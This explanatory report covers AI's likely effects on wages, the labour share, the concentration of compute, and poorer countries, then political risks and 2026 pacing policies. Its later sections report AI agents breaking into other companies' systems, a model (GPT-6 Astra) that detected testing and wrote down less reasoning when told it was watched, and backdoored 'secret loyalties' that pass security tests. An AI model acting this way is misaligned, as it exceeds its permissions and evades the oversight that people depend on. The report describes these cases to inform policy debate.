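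Acemoglu (2025) applied this approach to AI in a widely cited forecast, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving in those tasks to get the gain in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The 2024 version of the paper put this gain at no more than 0.66% over ten years.

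A critical essay, *contra acemoglu on ai*, explains how Acemoglu reached his estimate of a 0.66% total gain. About 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, and firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. A total gain of 0.66% then implies an average saving of just over 14% on each automated task. MIT Sloan, the business school of Acemoglu's university, reported a corresponding gain in national income of about 1%.

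All three inputs now look dated. The 20% came from ratings made in 2023, before AI agents could finish whole projects. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, which didn't measure how cheaply a language model could do office work. The cost saving came from early experiments in which people used AI as an assistant. To take invented numbers, if AI affected half of all tasks, firms found it worthwhile to automate half of those, and the saving on each was 30%, the gain would be 7.5%, about eleven times Acemoglu's figure. His forecast therefore depends heavily on the state of the technology when he made it.

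The essay's main criticism was that the paper claimed to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but left out the most important channels. One of these is research, since a technology that speeds up invention can raise productivity even in tasks where AI isn't used. The multiplication is also an approximation that works best for small changes, so it cannot describe an economy in which machines do nearly everything.

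### If no task stays beyond machines

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how complex they are for a machine. In their model, machines can do steadily more complex tasks as computing power grows. At low levels of automation, each advance raises wages because the economy becomes more productive. At higher levels, the displacement of workers outweighs this gain and wages fall.

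In the long run, wages depend on the hardest tasks. If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, machines reach it in finite time and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there is no limit, and enough very hard tasks remain, wages can rise forever.

The table below shows why, using the arithmetic of the earlier example and invented numbers in which output per worker doubles every ten years. In one column, the share of spending on human tasks falls by a third each decade but never reaches zero. In the other, it falls in a straight line and reaches zero in year 20.

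| Year | Output per worker | Pay if hard tasks always remain | Pay if all tasks are automated by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| **5** | 141 | 69 | 64 |
| **10** | 200 | 80 | 60 |
| **15** | 283 | 92 | 42 |
| **20** | 400 | 107 | 0 |

Pay rises in both columns for the first five years, so workers could not tell from rising wages which future they were in. The zero at the end is a simplification, because a person could still find work by charging no more than a machine would cost.

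Korinek and Suh simulated full automation within five years and within 20, the two ends of the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023 for the arrival of AGI. In both simulations, wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation. According to a summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), a fast enough burst of automation can also lower wages even if some tasks can never be automated.

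### Pay capped by the cost of compute

In the chapter *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also advises Anthropic, examines how far wages would fall. He assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it gets enough compute, and that compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing. Under these assumptions, people are still worth paying, because hiring a person frees compute for something else.

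Suppose an AI system needs 10 units of compute to match an hour of a paralegal's work filing documents, and 200 units to match an hour negotiating settlements. Each unit of compute could produce 20 cents' worth of output elsewhere in the economy. Paralegals would earn the most by specialising in negotiation, where each hour of their work saves 200 units of compute, worth $40. Their pay would settle at $40 an hour, because firms would use compute instead if they asked for more and would compete to hire them if they asked for less.

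With 100 such workers, who together are worth 20,000 units of compute, growth looks like this:

| Compute in the economy (units) | Output per hour | Hourly pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20,000** | $8,000 | $40 | 50% |
| **200,000** | $44,000 | $40 | 9% |
| **2,000,000** | $404,000 | $40 | 1% |

Nobody in this example becomes poorer, but almost all the new income goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo proves that labour's share of income approaches zero in the same way whatever mix of tasks the economy starts with.

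Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing (possibly energy and logistics), and supplementary work, which need not (perhaps hospitality or crafts). AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, but people may keep part of the supplementary work to themselves, though this would not make them rich. If the compute to do an hour of a musician's work cost $40 and audiences would pay only $15 for that hour, no one would use AI for the work and the musician would earn $15.

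The cap on wages can rise if AI also does scientific research. As knowledge grows, each unit of compute produces more, and so does each hour of work that replaces compute. In this version of the model, if compute grew by 20% a year and new ideas became harder to find at a moderate rate, wages might grow by 10% a year and output by 30%. Workers would get richer quickly, although labour's share of income would still shrink towards zero.

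Restrepo also argues that workers as a group must end up better paid than they were before AI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market they would not accept less than they could earn there. But this applies only to total wages, not to each person's, and it fails if the zone has to compete with data centres for land and energy. In *Discussion*, a reply to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that its comparison starts from an economy with no automation at all. Today's workers already benefit from machines that make their remaining skills scarce and valuable, and they could lose that advantage.

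The transition to this end point could be gradual or abrupt. If AI methods arrive while compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful but methods are lacking, each breakthrough can cut pay suddenly. A surgeon who earned $300 an hour because no machine could perform surgery might earn at most $100 once one could. Krugman has become more sceptical of extreme scenarios in which capital gains at labour's expense, but more worried about how AI will affect the rewards for traditionally valuable skills.

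Compute might stay scarce for a long time. Restrepo cites an estimate that all the world's computers could perform at most about 10²¹ operations a second, and others that put a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By these estimates, the world's computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, while there are billions of workers. AI may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job, and the stock of chips is growing fast, but people could know how to automate all work before they have enough computers to do it. Thompson and colleagues point out that yearly gains in the speed of ordinary processors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer.

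### Would capital take nearly all income?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published at the end of 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that it would. Capital has historically received between 20% and 40% of income in rich countries. They think this share has been stable because machines have needed people to operate them. Extra hammers lose their value when there are no more hands to hold them, so as capital accumulates, the return on it falls and wages rise.

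Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, adding machines per worker raises capital's share of income, and when it is below 1, the share falls. If capital starts with 40% of income and the number of machines per worker grows tenfold, the standard formula gives capital a share of 27% with an elasticity of 0.8 and 68% with an elasticity of 2. After a hundredfold increase, the shares are 17% and 87%.

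Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They expect AI and robots to change this by doing the work that machines have needed people for. The estimates describe machines that needed operators, so they neither support nor refute this prediction.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a long way but disputes that it would reach 100%. Unless machines become perfect substitutes for people, that would happen only if capital kept growing without limit relative to labour. Investors would have to keep finding new machines worth buying, however many already existed. They need a return that covers their impatience, perhaps 3% a year, and their equipment's loss in value. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value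 a year as better models make it obsolete, so new machines would always have to earn 33% a year. If returns ever fell below that, capital would stop growing relative to labour, and its share might settle at 70% or 80%.

A 33% return means a factory must produce machines worth as much as itself about every three years. Trammell and Patel imagine robot factories that copy themselves, perhaps faster than that, but such factories do not yet exist. Obsolescence may also be less of a constraint than Albrecht suggests, because the new models that make old equipment worthless also do more work per dollar invested.

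In Restrepo's model, a worker whom a machine can replace perfectly still earns what the machine would cost, and labour's share falls towards zero only as the number of machines grows. Albrecht therefore goes too far in saying that perfect substitution, his other route to a labour share of zero, would make labour worthless. Economic growth may also matter more to workers than whether capital's share is 80% or 100%. If the labour share fell from 60% to 20%, average pay would still rise as long as output per worker more than tripled.

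Shortages of land, energy and minerals could slow the growth of capital, because robots need space and even factories that can build copies of themselves need raw materials such as copper. Natural resources now receive only about 5% of world income, according to Trammell and Patel, so their owners' share could become much larger. That would limit the income of people who own robots, but the money would go to landlords and mine owners rather than workers. Scarcity could even hurt workers if data centres outbid them for land and power.

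### Work that people want from people

A robot might play the violin perfectly and still leave an audience wanting a human violinist. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that a mild preference of this kind could keep the labour share high. The essay supposes that each person's satisfaction is

10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*)),

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods, *L* is the amount of human service and *e* is again the mathematical constant. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1. But people soon tire of more of the same, and human service stays scarce while machine-made goods multiply. With *L* fixed at 1, the formula implies that people's share of spending is 9% when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. Everyone would already have all the machine-made goods they could want, and would spend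 almost everything on concerts, sport and other human company.

Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, for several reasons:

- Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented inventions. Some machine-made goods also keep their value because people or states use them against each other, as with weapons and legal services.
- Enjoying human service takes time. An hour at a concert is an hour away from whatever entertainment AI can produce, and if that became good enough, people might turn down even a free ticket.
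- AI can invent new products, so people need not tire of what machines make. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today, because companies kept developing alternatives.

The comparison with Coca-Cola is weaker than it looks because people also made the rival drinks, so the change moved income from some workers to others. The same is true of Trammell's example of Mongolia in the year 1000, where an economist might have predicted that songs would one day take up most spending. The money went instead to products like cars and telephones, which people also made. These cases show that one human product can lose spending to another, but human work as a whole has never had to compete with products that require no human work.

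Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of American national income. For these jobs alone to support a labour share of 60%, their wages would have to take up about a hundred times as much of that income. Care, teaching and hospitality would add to the total if customers insisted on a human, though many people may prefer a patient and tireless machine. Trammell grants that the human touch may prove more valuable than expected, since people already spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch stronger computers.

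Even a high labour share might not help most workers. If audiences wanted only the best human performers, a few stars could earn most of the wages while typical pay fell far behind.

### When could AI do most work?

The forecasts of 2026 differ by decades, and so do the events they forecast.

| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Futures Project, November 2026** | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 |
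| **AI Futures Project, November 2026** | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| **Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026** | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |
| **Survey of AI researchers cited by Trammell and Patel** | Machines can fully automate all human work | Median just after 2100 |

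The dates in the third row come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting contests) in April and May. A system counts only if it is on sale, handles at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as a person doing the same work. Most of the panel must also agree that it exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100, and the median date of 2050 applies only if it happens by then. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

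*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The first milestone concerns a single occupation, so AI could reach it long before threatening most jobs. The second covers all office work and sets a higher standard than the panel's milestone, because it requires AI to beat the top experts. Yet the forecasters give it about even odds of arriving some twenty years before the panel's median date for the easier milestone. Differences in definition therefore cannot explain the gap, and the two groups disagree about the speed of progress.

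They also had different evidence. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. The panel had answered six months earlier, and AI was already progressing faster than the panel expected. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

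The AI Futures Project has changed its dates considerably, however. Its original April 2025 scenario had AI automating its own development in 2027. By the end of 2025, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*, it had pushed its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader moved the forecast for fully automated coding up from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update brought the later milestones closer again. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the latest change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

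None of these milestones marks the date when wages would fall. If a system met the panel's definition but cost five times as much as a person, firms would not save money by replacing anyone with it, and in Restrepo's terms pay would be capped at five times the current wage. Before such a system could lower wages, its cost would have to fall, and firms would have to build or rent enough compute and reorganise their work.

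The three earlier milestones in the table also leave out most physical work. If AI could do office work well before robots could wire a house or care for a patient, electricians and nurses would keep their tasks, and demand for them might grow as the economy got richer. But former office workers would be looking for the same jobs, so pay for physical work could fall years before robots could do it, depending on how quickly people could retrain and how fast demand grew.

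## Who would hold the wealth and the power?

In Restrepo's model, almost all new income eventually goes to the owners of compute. Most of those owners today are large American companies. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70%, up from 63% in early 2024.

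All five are publicly traded, so millions of people own small stakes in them through pension funds. But share ownership is far more unequal than wages, so a shift of income from wages to profits would still widen the gap between rich and poor.

### Owners and users of compute

Companies that own chips often rent them to others. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for five leading developers. The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

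| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| **Anthropic** | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| **Meta Superintelligence Labs** | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
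| **SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)** | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use, so they pay much of their revenue to cloud companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of its suppliers are also its rivals. It rents chips from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI.

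Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% of the total and both grew at OpenAI's rate, while the world's compute kept growing at its current rate, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration, and doubts that growth could stay so fast unless AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

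An AI crash could concentrate ownership further. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their weakened rivals, as happened in the railway busts, unless regulators act first.

Compute is also unevenly spread across countries. Since 2022, 72% of it has gone to the United States, about 10% to China and about 18% to all other countries, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share is hard to measure. Chinese companies officially own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, but that figure omits smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, would raise it to roughly 9%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.8 million H100s, including rented capacity, but presents this estimate as reliable only to an order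 of magnitude. China is further behind in sales, since its six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

### How poorer countries could lose

A country can lose income to AI even if none of its own employers adopt it. Suppose a call-centre company in a poorer country earns $100 million a year from foreign clients. It pays $60 million in wages, on which the government collects $9 million in income tax. The clients then switch to an AI service that costs $30 million.

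The country loses $100 million of exports. Its government loses the $9 million, along with whatever tax it collected on the company's profits and the workers' spending. The clients save $70 million, the AI developer and its suppliers receive $30 million, and other governments tax both sums. A rich country that lost the same jobs could tax the developer if the developer were based there. The poorer country could not even put a sales tax on the AI service, because the customers are abroad.

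If the country's own firms buy AI services, their costs fall, but their fees go abroad and the developer may book the profit wherever taxes are lowest. Building a local alternative takes compute, which most poorer countries would have to rent from foreign companies.

In *The Global Impact of AI*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Their model accounts for each group of countries' exposure to AI, readiness to use it and access to the technology. They find that better preparation and access would probably not close the gap.

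Poor countries still gain in this model. If AI raised output by 8% in a rich country and 4% in a poor one, and the rich country started out 20 times as rich, it would end up about 20.8 times as rich. But these figures are averages for groups of countries, and a country that relied mainly on selling office work abroad could do much worse.

In a later IMF paper, *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) find that AI could also widen gaps within countries, both between skilled and less skilled workers and between older households that own assets and younger ones that depend on wages. They find that reforms to raise productivity and improve skills would help emerging economies adopt AI sooner and gain more from it.

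### How the gap could narrow

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the World Bank have measured how many people use AI, which is different from how much they earn from it. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* counts 1.2 billion users within three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But in some rich countries two in three people use AI tools, compared with close to 5% in many of the poorest.

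Poor internet access explains only part of this difference. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that in May 2025 internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. Visits to one website are a rough measure, since they leave out other chatbots and do not show what people used the answers for. Middle-income countries are much closer to the rich ones. They produced more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). But they have about three quarters of the world's people, so their use per person is still below average.

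Wider use of AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries because expertise is scarcest in poor ones. A village clinic without a doctor has more to gain from cheap medical advice than a city hospital with many specialists, provided the advice is good and the clinic has the medicines to act on it. A fall in the price of expertise helps countries that mostly buy it and hurts those that sell it. India does both, so its call centres could suffer while its rural patients benefit.

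Open-weight models help because a government or company can run them without paying the developer or asking its permission. Epoch AI describes them as not too far behind the best closed models. Running them still requires chips and electricity, and developers may stop publishing new ones. Many developing countries are also adopting cheaper systems for particular local needs, which the World Bank calls "Small AI". These could improve services, but the profits from the most advanced AI would still go elsewhere.

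### Why work gives people political power

Even a country that grew rich from AI might not share the money or the power widely. The argument that ordinary people would lose influence has four steps:

1. Governments need people's work and service. Income and payroll taxes supply about four fifths of the US government's revenue, and armies need soldiers who obey.
2. People can withhold both by striking, emigrating or refusing orders, so rulers have reason to offer them something in return. In 1918, after two years of conscription, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women.
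3. If AI did most of the work and the fighting, a government could draw its revenue from the owners of AI and its force from machines.
4. People could still strike or refuse to serve, but this would cost their rulers little.

The argument shows that people would have less leverage, but not that rulers would treat them worse. Leverage alone does not guarantee good treatment either. The Soviet Union depended on its workers and soldiers for seven decades but gave them few political rights.

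### Losing influence slowly

Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that step-by-step AI development could end in an existential catastrophe without a sudden leap in capability or an AI that sets out to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. A company that ignores its staff and customers fails, and a government whose officials won't cooperate gets little done. As AI takes over these roles, economies, governments and cultures can keep running while responding less to what people want.

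Each step may look sensible at the time. A firm replaces its managers with AI because a rival has already done so, and a ministry lets AI draft its rules because this is faster. The changes can reinforce one another, since companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that allow more of it. In the extreme case, nobody is in charge, because owners who overruled their AI managers would fall behind those who did not.

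In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) worry more about the people who stay in charge. They compare AI with oil, which can make a government rich even if it doesn't invest in its citizens. If companies and states earned their money from AI, they would have less reason to pay for schools or health care, because they would no longer need a skilled and healthy workforce. Powerful people would follow their incentives, and the public would slowly become poorer and weaker without anyone planning it.

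### Seizing power suddenly

A coup is different because someone plans it and it may be over in days. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people could let a tiny group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others deploy, such as military robots that pass security tests. A few people might also keep to themselves the best AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

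The report's summary, *AI-enabled coups*, points out that even dictators currently depend on others to carry out their orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because the forces sent to take the parliament building did not attack it. A plot that needs many people is also hard to hide. If it takes 50 officers and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, the plot has an 8% chance of staying secret. If AI cut the number of officers to five, that chance would rise to 77%.

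The plotters would also have to trust their AI. In a reply to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, a reader argues that a person who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take that power instead, because few people would be left to keep the AI in check.

Slow erosion would probably show up over years in tax receipts, wages and public spending. A coup might give no such warning, and it could happen while most people still had jobs. In that case, a general strike might still hurt the new rulers, but only until they could automate the strikers' work.

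### What oil-rich states show

Oil-rich states offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing most citizens. After companies found oil off Equatorial Guinea in the 1990s, its average income rose to one of the highest in Africa, but many of its people stayed poor under a president who had taken power in 1979. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are much more generous to their citizens, but give them little say in government. But Norway stayed a democracy and saved much of its oil money in a public fund.

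Political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters were more likely to have authoritarian governments. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. They suspected that other differences between oil states and other countries explained the earlier result. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appears only from about 1980, after governments had taken control of oil income that had gone to foreign companies.

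If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who collects the profits from AI. These profits now go to private companies, as oil profits once did. A government that taxed those companies heavily might stop depending on its citizens, as oil states did, and might come to depend on a few companies instead.

The comparison with oil may be too optimistic, because governments funded by oil still need soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse to cooperate, and advanced AI might replace them too. In other respects the comparison is too pessimistic. A single ministry can control an oilfield, but several rival companies build advanced AI, and anyone can copy an open-weight model. Oil exports tend to push up a country's currency and squeeze its other industries, whereas AI could make most industries more productive. The United States, where most AI wealth is now accumulating, also had elections and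 independent courts long before that wealth arrived, as Norway did before its oil wealth, though this reassurance does not extend to China.

### Would votes, law and rival owners hold?

Pensioners are good evidence for the critics of these arguments, because they suggest that people can have political power without being economically useful. Most neither work nor fight, yet they receive a large share of public spending in rich democracies, and politicians who try to cut their pensions often lose votes. But pensioners paid taxes for decades and have children who work. They also live in states that still need workers and soldiers, and no democracy has yet had to keep its promises to a population whose labour it did not need.

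Critics can also question whether people would lose influence without resisting. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and one similar account, notes that such scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. People who saw their jobs disappearing could vote for restrictions, protest or block new data centres long before they lost their leverage. A slow process gives them more time to notice and resist. But each step may seem too small to fight over, and a government that slows automation may fear falling behind a rival.

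The law protects people only if someone enforces it. Owners of AI have a strong interest in courts that work, since they need protection from one another and from the government. They may care less about laws that protect people without property. If machines replaced police and officials, enforcing a court ruling against the government would depend on whether those machines obeyed the law or whoever controlled them.

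Spreading AI among several owners protects better against a coup than against people slowly losing power. A company that tried to seize power would face others with similar systems and good reason to stop it, which is a reason to be wary of merging AI projects. But competing companies don't need to share their profits with the public, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition is part of what displaces people. Rival politicians may do more for the public, because they can win votes by promising a share of the gains, as long as elections still decide who governs.

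Workers are in a similar position to the declining state in the earlier bargaining example. Owners of AI could promise now to share future gains, but workers will find it hardest to hold them to that promise once nobody needs their labour. People therefore have most to gain from bargaining early, while a strike or a refusal to serve would still give them leverage. A one-off payment would not last, so they would do better to secure rights they can still enforce later, such as shares in the companies that own AI or public control over the machines that replace soldiers and police.

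## Which policies could slow the race and keep it stable?

A slower race would give the public more time to bargain over AI's gains and developers more time to make their systems safe. During 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported slowing down, but the American government declined to require it. By December several partial measures existed, but no rule limited how fast every developer could go.

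### From the employees' letter to the summit

In June Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* found the idea short on specifics. Anthropic cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model and acknowledged that the leading developers would need a credible way to show that they had slowed.

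On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. A week later more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers, including some senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stressed that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown and were not asking for one yet. Sam Altman, shaken by the break-in, said that the industry might have to pace itself so that society could harden its defences, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows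 for safety slowdown* (2026).

Dario Amodei did ask for a slowdown, on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. The essay proposed three steps:

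1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

*Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed the call, and that Altman too promised to let in evaluators.

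Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reported that Donald Trump asked American companies not to slow down, so that the country would keep its lead over China. Before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump wrote about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and said that China took the same position. The evidence that China refuses to slow down is weaker than the evidence that the US does, because it rests on Trump's account. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but a government could say that whether or not it wanted to slow down.

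The summit ended on 25 September with two modest results: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House announced both, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed them.

### What the White House Accord commits companies to

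Four days later Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The document is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. It describes four layers of control for any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

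- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and that stop it hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investment examines the Accord's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and they use "will" only for a promise to meet regularly and set standards. The official argues that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a promise worded that way.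 This reading is a little harsh, since the text also states that the companies "are committed to doing this", but there is no penalty for failing to do it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord appoints no common auditor and sets no common method of testing.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and spoke of its "self-policing aspect". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read its terms as an invitation to press ahead. That is fair about speed, because none of the four layers limits it. Some people with influence over the race also did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among the guests who did not, and both companies own many of the chips that frontier developers rent.

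The Accord has since become more concrete. Reuters reported in December that the six companies had until the end of that month to form their internal teams and hire auditors, and that minimum standards for the controls were due by 31 January 2027.

### Two plans in one day

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for a federal law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises them:

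- Developers must assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company.
- Developers wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
- Developers must meet safety thresholds before they advance further.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted such a law to let states go further and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control.

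Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman complained that they often make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference between the plans is that Amodei would leave the decision to the law and OpenAI would leave it to an agreement between companies. OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

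Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December with objections to OpenAI's proposed way of measuring capability.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean in practice, and fears that hurried politicians will adopt a flawed version. The word covers at least six policies, which are at very different stages of development.

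| Instrument | Tried by December 2026 | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessments and audits** | State and European rules, a voluntary federal review, the Accord | A federal power to block a model |
| **Evaluators inside companies** | Begun at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI | Access that a company cannot withdraw |
| **Waiting period** | 14 days at Anthropic | 60 to 90 days for everyone |
| **Cap on capability** | OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on one measure | Any agreed limit |
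| **Crisis communication** | US–China channel agreed | A record of use in an AI emergency |
| **International limit** | Nothing | All of it |

### Audits before release

A risk assessment makes a developer write down what could go wrong, and an audit lets someone else check that assessment. Either can delay a dangerous AI model if a bad result has consequences. Otherwise, they do little to slow development. In Gan's model of three companies, even a strict safety requirement without a limit on development speed left most of the danger in place.

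The tests are also getting harder to trust. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez recounts that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less of it. The testers reported that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. An audit regime has to settle in advance whether the developer must prove that a model is safe or the auditor must prove that it is dangerous, because that determines whether a model can be released after an inconclusive test.

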